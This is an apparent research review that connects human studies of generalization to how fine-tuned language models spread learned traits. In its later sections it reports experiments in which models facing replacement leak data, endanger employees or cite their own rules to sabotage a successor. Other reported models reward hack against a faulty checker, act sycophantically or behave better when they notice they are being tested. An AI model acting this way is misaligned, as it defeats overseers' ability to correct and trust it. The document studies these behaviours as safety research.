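| 10 | 0.1% | 2% |

If only these two hypotheses are possible, a single legal example settles the matter, since the narrow one gives it no chance of occurring.

All of this depends on the examples being random draws from the concept itself, an assumption psychologists call strong sampling. Under weak sampling, something unrelated to the concept determines which cases the learner sees. For example, a developer's examples might all be medical questions simply because a hospital supplied them. The absence of legal questions is then not evidence about the rule. Every hypothesis that fits the examples gets the same likelihood, so more examples of the same kind don't help the learner choose between them.

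The size principle also conflicts with the theory of stored examples. In Nosofsky's generalized context model, each new medical example adds a little to the total similarity and so makes the habit more likely everywhere, including in law, whereas under the size principle it makes the habit less likely in law. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions* that the leading models of the two kinds make qualitatively different predictions. Anyone forecasting the effect of a larger dataset has to choose between them.

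### What variety adds

Tenenbaum and Griffiths imagine a doctor who measures a hormone in three healthy patients and wants to know which other levels are healthy. If s is the width of the narrowest range that holds all n results, a range wider by d has a relative likelihood of (s/(s + d))^n. With d = 20, this is 0.22 for levels of 30, 50 and 60, but 0.02 for levels of 52, 57 and 60, and less than 0.001 for 58, 59 and 60. Tightly bunched examples are therefore strong evidence against a wide range, even when there are only three.

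With two hormones, the same calculation gives a wider healthy range for the one that varies more in the sample, and people's estimates followed the same pattern in an early experiment by Tenenbaum. The equivalent prediction for a fine-tuned model is that if the examples cover many topics in one fixed format, the trait will generalize across topics but not across formats.

A different theory also makes variety important. In *Category-based induction* (1990), Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues studied arguments such as "Grizzly bears love onions. Therefore, all bears love onions". They proposed that such an argument is stronger when its premises cover the conclusion's category better. Coverage is the average similarity between each member of the category and the most similar animal in the premises. Suppose that the only mammals were lions, tigers, mice and rats, with a similarity of 0.8 within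 each pair of relatives and 0.2 between the pairs. A fact about lions and tigers would have a coverage of 0.6 (the average of 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2). A fact about lions and mice would have a coverage of 0.9, so it would better support a conclusion about all mammals.

Unlike the size principle, this measure never predicts less generalization from an extra example, because adding a premise can't make the nearest one farther away. Heit (2000) lists both number and diversity among the factors that make people generalize more, but adds that too much diversity may not help even adults. The finding that more examples increase generalization doesn't refute the size principle, which predicts narrowing only when the extra examples come from the same restricted range.

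In the classic experiment on variety in training, published in 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to sort patterns of dots made by moving the dots of a few original patterns. According to the abstract (reproduced on a Psychology Software Tools support page), people who learned more variable patterns were better at classifying new, highly distorted ones. They also classified the originals, which they had never seen, more easily than other new patterns.

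Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022), in *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, conclude from research in many fields that varied examples make learning harder at first but eventually more general. In a caption on Newswise, Raviv gives the example of a network that learns to identify a fox from rotated, recoloured and partly hidden pictures. The variation helps because it shows which features don't matter.

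It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from variety itself. Gorman and Goldstone (2022), in *An instance-based model account of the benefits of varied practice*, trained people to launch projectiles on a computer and noted that much earlier research had ignored how varied and constant training differ in their similarity to the test items. A varied set is more likely to contain something close to any given test item, and that alone could improve performance. Comparisons of fine-tuning datasets would have the same problem. A model trained on ten topics may do better on law simply because one of those topics, tax, is closely related to it.

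### How people infer the scope of a moral rule

Most people think a rule against breaking promises forbids them to break their own but doesn't require them to stop others from breaking theirs. The philosopher Shaun Nichols explains this with the size principle. A person's own broken promises are a small part of all broken promises, so if children hear only about people breaking their own promises, the narrower rule is the better inference. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues made this argument in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), as an alternative to theories that attribute such distinctions to emotion or an innate moral grammar.

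*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about a paper, describes experiments in which participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged new cases. It reports that participants who saw only harmful actions extended the rule to other actions and outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent an outcome. Participants applied the rule to such failures only when the examples included them.

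One violation was enough to produce this narrow reading. The size principle can't easily explain that by itself, because a single example favours a hypothesis half as wide by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people expect a new rule to concern actions because most of the rules they have already learned do. They tested this by first teaching participants either three rules against allowing an outcome or three against producing one. Those who had learned rules against allowing outcomes were more likely to give a new rule the same wide scope, and three such rules had more effect than one. So the prior odds in Bayes' rule depend partly on earlier learning, and for a language model, the documents it is trained on before fine-tuning could have a similar effect.

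*Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) tested how people infer whom a rule covers. The researchers showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants from two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then labelled four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, as violating an island rule. Participants had to decide whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule. The researchers varied the size of the group that supplied the violations. If that group made up only 20% of the island, it would be very unlikely for all four violations to come from it if the rule applied to everyone.

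| Share of the island in the group with the violations | Rule applies to the other group: size principle, equal priors | Rule applies to the other group: adults' judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 29% | 48% |
| 100% | 50% | 70% |

Adults' judgements moved in the predicted direction but were much more inclusive than predicted. Partington and colleagues attribute the gap to a prior that favours rules that apply to everyone. That can't be the whole explanation, because a prior multiplies the odds by the same amount in every condition. Between the 20% and 80% conditions, the formula multiplies the odds of an inclusive rule by 4⁴, or 256. The adults' odds rose by a factor of only about 2.4, less than the fourfold increase that a single violation should have caused. Perhaps some participants apply any rule to everybody, which would make the average judgement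 differ less between conditions.

The team also tested 120 children. When the violations came from the 20% group, seven- and eight-year-olds extended the rule to the other group in 38% of their judgements, and five- and six-year-olds did so in 66%. The younger children's judgements hardly depended on the size of the group. If fine-tuned models resembled people of any age, a narrow set of examples would limit a value's scope somewhat, but far less than the formula implies.

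People also have to judge cases that no example covers. *Unspoken Rules* (2018) found that participants who learned a few prohibitions assumed that everything else was allowed, while those who learned permissions assumed that everything else was forbidden. Participants who learned one prohibition and one permission still tended to treat other actions as allowed, though less so if an action might do harm. A model fine-tuned on refusals might likewise end up with the opposite default from one fine-tuned on approved requests, but this is a guess from human behaviour.

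Moral learning also depends on more than the number of examples. *Learning social rules* includes the objection that people can ask what a rule is for and extend it to other cases where the same purpose applies. May similarly argues that adults revise their morals by noticing inconsistencies. Many Americans came to accept gay people after a relative or friend came out, which looks unlike statistical inference from labelled violations.

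### Herd's proposal to broaden alignment training

In January 2026, Seth Herd proposed deliberately using varied examples to make a model's values generalize further. Herd had spent about two decades in a laboratory that built neural networks as models of the brain. The laboratory had trained a network to recognize common objects, and Herd uses the example of forks to explain why "outside the training data" is too crude a category.

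A familiar fork seen from a new angle is barely outside the training data. If the network has seen forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork falls between examples it has seen. A two-tined or six-tined fork is harder to recognize, because it resembles the training forks in material, shape and lighting but lies outside their range in number of tines, the dimension that matters most. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a glass table, is far from the training data on several dimensions at once. According to Herd, training a chatbot and hoping that it would run the world well requires generalizing about as far.

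Herd proposes broadening training in two ways. The first is to vary relevant dimensions, such as the number of tines on a fork, to show how far the concept extends. For alignment, this means including more kinds of decision, such as whether to evade human control, what to do with an opportunity to take power, and how to reason about one's own goals. The second is to vary irrelevant dimensions, such as the pattern on a fork's surface, so that the network learns to ignore them. For alignment, these are the setting, the details, the length of the conversation and how much the model may reason before answering. Herd suggests generating such scenarios automatically and adding them as a small proportion of training to keep the cost low.

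This agrees with both the size principle and the coverage theory, which favour broad conclusions from varied examples. But one reader replied that nobody knows how to identify the relevant dimensions of text, and that the space of possible inputs is so large that covering even slightly more of it could make the examples much sparser. Herd conceded the first point and worried that a model may distinguish honesty in general from honesty when someone can check, so training meant to reward the former might mostly reinforce the latter.

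Developers can still vary the dimensions they can name, then measure the effects. But any dimension they overlook stays constant across the dataset, however varied the examples look to them.

Another reader objected that Anthropic had apparently tried something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model had become better at noticing when it was being evaluated. Unusual moral dilemmas look like tests. If good behaviour always occurs alongside signs of a test, it can come to depend on those signs, just as it can come to depend on a name or instruction. Herd called this really bad news and guessed that the scenarios had been too few and too similar in form. More varied and realistic scenarios might prevent this dependence, but no experiment in the discussion showed that they would.

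A third objection was that a process able to generate good decisions for unfamiliar situations could make those decisions itself. The answer in the discussion was that a trained model takes less compute to use afterwards, and that a capable model might ignore instructions more easily than its own training. Herd also worries that a strong reasoner could notice a conflict between what it was trained to say about its goals and what the rest of its training rewarded.

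### Number and variety in fine-tuning

No published experiment appears to have tested the size principle in fine-tuning. Researchers have varied the diversity of training data, but mostly to improve performance. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) relates the diversity of machine-written data to prediction error on story completion and questions about long texts. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) describes fine-tuning models, mainly Llama-2-7B, on series of datasets built to range from minimal to maximal diversity. Neither study is about how far a trait spreads.

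*Facts in Stats* (2025) comes closer to the human research, although it studies a model's initial training rather than fine-tuning. The researchers placed facts in varying numbers of text templates and tested whether the model could recall them in new ones. Low template diversity could severely damage recall, statistical accuracy or both. High diversity gave the best results only with enough training, and moderate diversity was best when training was short. This matches the pattern Raviv and colleagues describe in people, and suggests that a brief fine-tuning run may not benefit from a very varied dataset.

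How varied a dataset is depends on how similarly the model represents its examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared the directions in which different harmful datasets moved an Olmo model's activations. The directions for medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, at −0.04. The medical and financial datasets share an advice-seeking format that the code dataset lacks. The paper also tested prompts rewritten in other formats with the same content, and found that format affected emergent misalignment. Adding financial advice to medical advice may therefore add less variety than the difference in topic suggests.

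Existing results on the number of examples fit the size principle badly. Askin and colleagues trained each of their models on 4,100 prompts with one task and one topic. If a wider lesson covered just twice as many cases, the size principle would favour the narrow lesson by a factor of 2^4,100. No reasonable prior could overcome that, yet the misalignment spread readily to other topics. Similarly, in the German experiment by Clarke and colleagues, more examples of one narrow task made the Gemma model's habit spread further beyond that task.

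A likely reason is that supervised fine-tuning usually teaches the model to predict only the answers, whereas the size principle depends on how probable the prompts are under each hypothesis. If a narrow habit and a wide one produce the same answers to the training prompts, they have the same error, so the training data don't favor either one, as would be the case under weak sampling. Which one the model learns must then depend on something else, such as which requires a smaller change to the model.

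Language models can generalize very differently from people when the examples are in the prompt. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) compared people with o1-mini, an older OpenAI model, on a game in which a few numbers illustrate a hidden concept. Given a single number, people accepted some nearby numbers and some related by a rule, such as other multiples of five. The model mostly accepted only the number it had seen. Its answers best matched those of a learner that has no priors and always picks the hypothesis under which the examples are most probable, which for a single number is the hypothesis that contains only that number.

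The same study gives another reason not to rely too heavily on the size principle for people. Bazigaran and Sohn measured how far the answers from each version of the Bayesian model were from human answers, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The standard version scored 0.36, and removing the size principle changed the score only slightly, to 0.33. Removing the priors raised it to 0.66, and removing the averaging over hypotheses raised it to 0.60.

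A fairly simple, direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one model on either 500 or 5,000 examples of a trait, drawn from either one topic or ten, with the same number of training steps. Researchers could then measure how often each copy shows the trait in domains missing from its training data, which is the outcome *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) studies. To avoid the problem Gorman and Goldstone identified, the test topics should be equally close to the nearest training topic in every condition. With a single topic, the size principle predicts that the trait will spread less after 5,000 examples than after 500, while the generalized context model predicts that it will spread more.

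## What the model already knows and the reasons it is given

When the examples fit a narrow lesson and a broad one equally well, the learner's existing knowledge can determine which one is learned. In people, this knowledge affects both the dimension along which they generalize a new fact and how far they generalize it. For language models, the most direct evidence comes from experiments that vary a model's earlier training and then fine-tune each version on the same examples.

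### Different facts follow different similarities

Heit and Rubinstein (1994), in *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning*, found that people generalize anatomical and behavioural facts differently. People who hear that chickens have a liver with two chambers think it fairly likely that hawks do too, and more likely than if they had heard it about tigers. If the fact is that an animal prefers to feed at night, they generalize it to hawks more readily from tigers than from chickens. Hawks share much of their anatomy with chickens, since both are birds, but they hunt, as tigers do.

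In another experiment, participants rated how similar pairs of animals were in anatomy and in behaviour. Only anatomical similarity influenced their inferences about anatomy, while both kinds influenced their inferences about behaviour. No single measure of similarity can produce this pattern. A developer who measures the distance between medical and legal questions once and uses that figure for every trait could therefore make wrong predictions. The two may be close when the trait is admitting uncertainty, since the evidence is often incomplete in both, but far apart when the trait is recommending blood tests.

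Which similarity matters also depends on who is judging. Heit describes a study of tree experts in which taxonomists expected trees in the same scientific family to share biological properties, while maintenance workers relied more on practical groupings, such as trees that give good shade.

Existing knowledge also affects how many examples people need before they generalize. In a 1983 experiment by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, participants heard about the inhabitants of an imaginary island. They inferred a lot about a group's skin colour from one member, but little about how common obesity was in the group. When they heard about the electrical conductivity of one sample of an invented metal, they expected nearly all other samples to be the same. The effect of a larger fine-tuning dataset may similarly depend on the kind of trait it teaches.

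Children can learn how widely a type of fact applies. In another study that Heit reviews, young children normally extended a new fact about one breed of dog to other dogs. The experimenters then taught some of the children that one breed finds birds and another pulls sleds. When these children heard that a third breed looks after sheep, they tended to restrict the fact to that breed.

The shape bias is a better-known learned tendency. By the age of three, children who hear a name for an unfamiliar object usually extend it to objects of the same shape, whatever their size, colour or material. Smith, Jones and colleagues (2002), in *Object Name Learning Provides On-the-Job Training for Attention*, tested the proposal that learning names teaches children to attend to shape. *How Specific is the Shape Bias?* considers the alternative that children have a general belief that shape shows what kind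 of thing an object is. In its experiments, children showed the same bias when choosing an object of the same kind or generalizing other properties relevant to its category. This fits a general belief better than a habit tied to names, though such a habit could also spread to other tasks.

On either account, the child has the bias before seeing the new object, so an observer who knows about it can predict how the child will generalize from a single example. In Kruschke's ALCOVE model, the bias would appear as high initial attention to shape.

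### Explaining examples helps people find the broader pattern

People also generalize differently when they look for a reason behind the examples. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, showed 150 adults eight drawings of alien robots, four labelled "glorps" and four labelled "drents". Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so sorting by body shape was right for 75% of the robots. All the glorps had pointy feet and all the drents had flat ones, so sorting by feet was right for all eight. The foot pattern was harder to notice because each robot's feet had a different shape.

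Each robot stayed on the screen with its label for 50 seconds. Half the participants typed why it might belong to its category, and the other half typed a description of it. All the participants then classified new robots, including some with unfamiliar feet, and reported what they thought distinguished the categories. Among the 75 who explained, 26 gave the foot rule and 14 the body rule. Among the 75 who described, 6 gave the foot rule and 40 the body rule.

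Explaining still helped in two further experiments, where the researchers replaced describing with less restrictive tasks and told everyone in advance that they would have to classify robots later.

| Task in the comparison group | Explainers who found the foot rule | Comparison group who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Describing each robot | 26 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
| Thinking aloud | 48 of 120 | 16 of 120 |
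| Studying freely | 17 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

Participants who described the robots mentioned feet more often than those who explained, so extra attention to the feet doesn't account for the first result. The explainers used more abstract terms, such as "pointy", that could apply to several robots. Williams and Lombrozo argue that a good explanation shows how a case fits a general pattern, so people who try to explain look for patterns that cover as many cases as possible.

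Even so, nearly two thirds of the explainers across the three experiments missed the rule. The researchers also warn that explaining could mislead people when the examples have no real pattern or are too few and unrepresentative. They suggest that this could lead to conspiracy theories and stereotypes.

### The same robots with different labels

*Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning* (Williams and Lombrozo, 2013) describes later experiments with robots that could be sorted perfectly by either their feet or their antennae. Robots in one category had pointy feet and a shorter left antenna, and robots in the other had flat feet and a shorter right antenna. Some of the 407 students saw the nonsense labels from the earlier study, while others saw the labels "outdoor" and "indoor". A student could easily imagine why outdoor robots might need different feet, but not why they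 would need a shorter left antenna.

Half the students explained the categories and half studied freely. The table shows how they then classified new robots.

| Task and labels | By feet | By antennae | By overall similarity to the studied robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free study, nonsense labels | 36% | 21% | 42% |
| Free study, informative labels | 30% | 16% | 50% |
| Explaining, nonsense labels | 32% | 60% | 7% |
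| Explaining, informative labels | 61% | 30% | 7% |

Everyone saw the same eight robots. Changing the labels reversed which dimension most students used when they were told to explain, but the informative labels had little effect on students who studied freely.

The drawback of explaining was that students who did it usually found only one pattern, and those who found one were less likely than free-study students to find the other as well.

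In a third experiment, with 543 participants, the researchers hid the label-related feature on two of the eight robots. The other feature was visible on all eight, so it had better support. Participants who saw informative labels and explained still relied on the partly hidden feature more than other participants did, so a plausible reason partly made up for weaker evidence. In a fourth experiment, explaining had less of this effect when participants believed their prior knowledge was irrelevant to the categories.

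### The same cheeses, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on language models. A model spec is a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave. Developers usually write or generate conversations that follow the spec and fine-tune the model on them. In model spec midtraining, they first train the model on a varied collection of invented documents that discuss the spec and the reasons for it. This stage normally comes after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text.

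In the simplest experiment, the fine-tuning conversations expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone with these tastes might like affordable things, American things or just those particular cheeses. The team wrote one spec that justified the preferences by affordability and another that justified them by pro-America values. It trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second. It then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese conversations.

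The two copies differed on subjects unrelated to cheese. The first consistently preferred more affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-America positions on economic and cultural questions. The team repeated the training four times with different random seeds.

The documents alone produced some of this effect. But copies trained on the documents and as general assistants, without the cheese conversations, showed the intended value less than copies trained on both the documents and the conversations. The cheese conversations therefore strengthened a value that they did not specify. In Bayesian terms, the documents seem to have changed the prior probabilities of lessons that fitted the conversations equally well. The robot labels had a similar role, although they only hinted at a reason, while the documents stated one.

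Other researchers are trying the method on more important values than cheese preferences. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used it to study how robustly a model can learn compassion for animals, and released a test called ANIMA to measure the result.

### From conversations to an email agent

Li and colleagues also tested how midtraining affects more serious misbehaviour. In these tests, the model works as a company's email agent and learns from its context that the company may replace it. It could try to prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

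The fine-tuning data contained only single exchanges, each with one user message and one answer that followed the spec. The tests differed in several ways at once. They involved long contexts and tool use, the model had to discover the opportunity for harm by itself, and behaving well required it to accept being replaced.

The team addressed self-preservation directly in the spec. They explained why fear of termination can undermine good judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

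The table gives the average percentage of misaligned behaviour across the tests. The comparison method, based on deliberative alignment, used conversations with written reasoning before each answer.

| Model | Original rate | Conversations with reasoning, no midtraining | Midtraining and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Chat training clearly failed to generalize in Qwen2.5, where the conversations removed less than a third of the misbehaviour. In Qwen3, they removed about three quarters, which left much less for midtraining to remove.

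On both models, midtraining followed by training on conversations without reasoning did better than training on conversations with reasoning but no midtraining. This could help developers who read a model's reasoning to check for bad intentions, since training directly on that reasoning may make it less reliable.

It is less clear how far the benefit of midtraining extends. The email tests were very different from the conversations, but self-preservation was a main subject of the spec. The experiment shows that documents can help a value generalize to situations the conversations did not cover, but it doesn't test whether the value would generalize to a subject missing from both the documents and the conversations.

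The advantage also shrank as the team added more fine-tuning data. They varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words). With midtraining, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach a similar result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the conversations left out reasoning, but only about 10 times fewer when they included it.

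Qwen3 almost never misbehaved when trained on the most reasoning data, with or without midtraining. A harder test might show a difference, but midtraining may add little for developers who train heavily on reasoning. These ratios also don't account for training on the documents, and they come from one training run per setting.

The order of training may matter too. In the cheese experiment, the models were trained on the documents before they learned to act as assistants. A team member explained in the online discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining* that the email experiment started from finished assistants to see whether midtraining could improve them. A reader there argued that the documents should come before a model has any concept of itself, because otherwise it might learn that its trainers want to see certain characteristics and just pretend to have them.

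### Bare rules, explained rules and extra subrules

Developers disagree about how much to rely on explicit rules. Detailed rules cover more situations, but a model that has learned the reason for a rule might behave well in situations that no rule covers. Li and colleagues compared three specs built around the same five rules, using the same amount of training data for each. The first contained only the rules and what they required. The second added explanations of the values behind them. The third split each rule into many subrules and was as long as the second.

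Both longer specs led to less misalignment in the email tests than the bare rules did. The team also checked the models' reasoning for what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. For example, a model with a rule about protecting the company might cite that rule as a reason to sabotage its replacement.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
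|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

The explanations worked better than the subrules on this measure, though the difference for Qwen3 is small. This loosely resembles the robot experiments, where people who looked for reasons were more likely to find the rule that covered every case. But those people wrote their own explanations, while the models were trained on explanations they were given. The result is a good argument for including reasons in a spec, but weaker evidence that reasons generalize better than detailed rules, since both reduced misalignment overall.

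### Knowing a value without acting on it

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* tests the method on Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. Researchers trained the model on documents about a Gemini with certain good traits, and then on single exchanges in which it showed those traits while giving difficult advice. They evaluated it in four kinds of situation unlike those exchanges, including a version of the email test and one in which it acted as a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm delusions.

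Training on the exchanges alone improved the results on all four tests, so chat training generalized more reliably here than it had in Qwen2.5. Midtraining helped on most of the tests. The team spent weeks without getting a positive result from midtraining, and it often severely damaged the model's general abilities. They suspect that starting from a model without chat training helped, because midtraining then had no chat skills to erase.

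Midtraining was much better than the exchanges at teaching the model to name the traits. The researchers asked it questions such as "What are three important values?" and scored how well its answers matched their list of traits. Early midtrained versions did better on these questions but did not reliably show the traits in conversation, so a developer can't assume that a model that can describe a value will act on it.

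In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) found a similar gap in factual knowledge and a way to measure it before fine-tuning. They took facts that models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal, so Europe became "crab" and Asia became "zebra". They fine-tuned models on some of the new pairs, such as Paris and crab, without mentioning continents. A model that then gave "crab" for Munich had probably used its knowledge that Munich and Paris are on the same continent.

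Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well a linear probe could identify a place's continent from the model's activations for its name. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activations, so it succeeds only if the model represents the information in a fairly simple way. They repeated the experiment with 70 kinds of fact and 11 models.

Within each model, how well the new pairs generalized correlated more strongly with the probe's accuracy (0.87 to 0.92) than with the model's accuracy in recalling the original facts (0.63 to 0.74). The probe also helped predict mistakes. Of the fine-tuned models' wrong answers, 21.5% were among the probe's top three guesses, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers.

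Animal labels for facts are very different from values, so these results apply to traits only by analogy. They suggest a check that takes little compute. Before fine-tuning on the cheese conversations, a developer could test how well a linear probe separates affordable goods from expensive ones, and American goods from foreign ones. If the probe did much better on price, the preference might be more likely to generalize by price. The midtraining experiment would be a good place to try this, because the documents might change how well the probe separates these goods.

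### Distance from the default persona

A language model already has a default persona, the character it shows when no instruction asks for another, which is usually a helpful assistant. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that this persona influences the model's behaviour in every context, even when a system prompt asks for a different character. On this view, fine-tuning in a context that brings out the default persona changes something all contexts share, so the new behaviour spreads widely. If the context brings out a very different character, the change mostly stays with that character.

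The first finding was that default tendencies persist despite instructions to the contrary. The original Qwen3-4B model refused every harmful request. After fine-tuning without a system prompt, it accepted all of them, and it still accepted 26.2% when given a system prompt to refuse. Prompting the original model to accept harmful requests raised acceptance only to 76.1%.

For the main test, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy, and reward hacking. Reward hacking here meant writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. The goblin behaviour refers to a real case in which OpenAI rewarded creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona and its chatbot began to mention goblins in other conversations. The team trained each model on each behaviour under 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned models.

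They defined the narrowness of a learned behaviour as

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

The average leaves out prompts that explicitly ask for the behaviour. A Qwen model trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, so its narrowness was 16.6 points. Low narrowness means the behaviour spread widely only if it is common under both kinds of prompt, because a behaviour the model barely learned would also score low.

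To measure each prompt's distance from the default persona, the team gave each original model 10,000 pieces of web text under that prompt and averaged the activations at the end of the input. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity between this average and the average with no added system prompt.

Behaviour spread less when the training prompt was further from the default. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The paper's abstract reverses the relation by describing a correlation with similarity, but the results in the body consistently use distance.

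A developer could use this measure to rank possible system prompts before fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues caution that it predicts which prompts will give narrower results but not how far a particular behaviour will spread.

The team also tested which parts of the input the learned behaviour depended on. They restored the original model's activations either at the system prompt or at the fixed symbols that introduce the assistant's answer. Restoring them at the system prompt removed more of the effect for behaviours that stayed narrow, while restoring them at the fixed symbols removed more for behaviours that spread. The symbols are the same in every conversation, so it makes sense that changes there would affect many contexts.

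### Moving a context closer to the default

The correlation doesn't prove that the default persona has a special role, because a prompt far from the default may also be far from most of the other test prompts. Ordinary similarity between contexts could then explain the result. Zhao and colleagues therefore changed the distances deliberately.

In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on one behaviour without a system prompt and then on another behaviour under a different prompt. When the first round taught the model to mention goblins, it moved the later prompts closer to the default persona and reduced the narrowness of sycophancy from 20.7 to 7.4 points. When both rounds taught the model to mention goblins, narrowness fell from 63.5 to 4.8, but this is less surprising because the first round had already taught the habit in the default context. The children who learned that each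 breed of dog has its own job later generalized more narrowly, so earlier learning can make generalization either broader or narrower.

In another experiment, the team trained the model to answer 8,000 pieces of web text under a "playful mentor" prompt exactly as it would without the prompt. This moved the prompt close to the default without teaching any of the four behaviours. For comparison, they trained the playful mentor to answer like other characters, and also trained two characters unrelated to the later test. The model then learned behaviours under the playful mentor prompt, and the table shows how narrow they were.

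| First round of training | Distance from default | Goblins | Sycophancy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful mentor answers like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful mentor answers like an angel | 0.0106 | 60.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 |
| Two unrelated characters | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the default persona gave the widest spread for all three behaviours, as the theory predicts, but the size of the change varied greatly. Although the distance fell by 94%, the narrowness of the goblin habit fell by only 17%, while reward hacking became equally common in and out of its training context. Sycophancy also spread more after the unrelated training, which hardly changed the distance, so some of its wider spread may come from extra training of any kind.

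A simpler possibility is that training a model to answer under a prompt as it would without one teaches it to ignore the prompt. Anything it later learns under that prompt would then also appear elsewhere, whether or not the default persona has a special role.

### Keeping the default persona unchanged

If behaviour spreads through the default persona, protecting that persona during fine-tuning should limit the spread. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changes in the model's answers under the default prompt:

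total loss = loss on the training examples + difference between the original and current answers under the default prompt

The difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. With the penalty, the Qwen model trained as "a helpful assistant" mentioned goblins in 61.0% of its answers under that prompt and 4.5% under others. Reward hacking under other prompts fell from 69.5% to 10.7% with the penalty, but rose slightly under the training prompt, from 69.0% to 74.2%.

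Adding the original model's default answers to the training data worked about as well. As with other contrasting examples, the developer still needs to test for prompts that bring the behaviour back.

The penalty had a stronger effect in reinforcement learning. The team trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty checker that accepted worthless tests written by the model. After ordinary training, the model cheated in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the system prompt, even when the prompt forbade cheating. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt, including the one used in training. Accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 44.2% with the penalty and to 45.4% without it.

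The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning can strengthen cheating only after the model happens to try it, and that the penalty makes the model less likely to try. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, shows the model the behaviour directly. A standard penalty on changes under the training prompt also stopped the cheating but lost much of the accuracy gain, while inoculation prompting left cheating rates between 23% and 45%.

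All these experiments used fixed system prompts as contexts. In ordinary use, a context can also develop over several turns of conversation or come from a document the user supplies. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether distance from the default persona predicts how far behaviour spreads in those cases.

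## Judging whether the model follows a rule or resembles its examples

A developer may know which dimension a model relies on without knowing how the model uses it. The model might follow a rule and show the trained behaviour whenever some condition holds, even in cases that are otherwise unfamiliar. Or its behaviour might depend on how closely a new case resembles its training examples, and weaken as the resemblance decreases.

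Suppose a model is trained to admit uncertainty on medical questions where the evidence is incomplete. The table compares two lessons it might learn.

| New question | Rule: admit uncertainty if the evidence is incomplete | Similarity to the medical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Does a new drug have rare side effects? | Admits uncertainty | Admits uncertainty |
| How many chambers does the heart have? | Answers plainly | Probably admits uncertainty |
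| Is this old manuscript a forgery? | Admits uncertainty | Probably answers confidently |
| How many sides does a hexagon have? | Answers plainly | Answers plainly |

Only the questions about the heart and the manuscript distinguish the two lessons. To predict the model's behaviour, a developer needs to know the rule's exact condition if the model follows a rule, or the distances and attention weights if it relies on similarity. A mistaken rule is also more dangerous far from the training data, because the model still applies it there at full strength.

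### The 5-4 task

Psychologists have argued for decades about which of these people do. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people judge new cases entirely by their similarity to stored examples. Nosofsky later extended this theory into the generalized context model. To test it, Medin and Schaffer used a small set of categories that became known as the 5-4 task, because one category has five members and the other has four. Each item has four features with two possible values, written here as 1 and 0:

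Category A: 1110, 1010, 1011, 1101, 0111

Category B: 1100, 0110, 0001, 0000

Members of A mostly have 1s and members of B mostly have 0s, but no single feature sorts all nine items correctly. Comparing 1110 with 1010 tests whether people judge items by their similarity to an average or ideal member of each category. If they do, 1110 should be easier, because it shares three features with the ideal A (1111) and 1010 shares only two.

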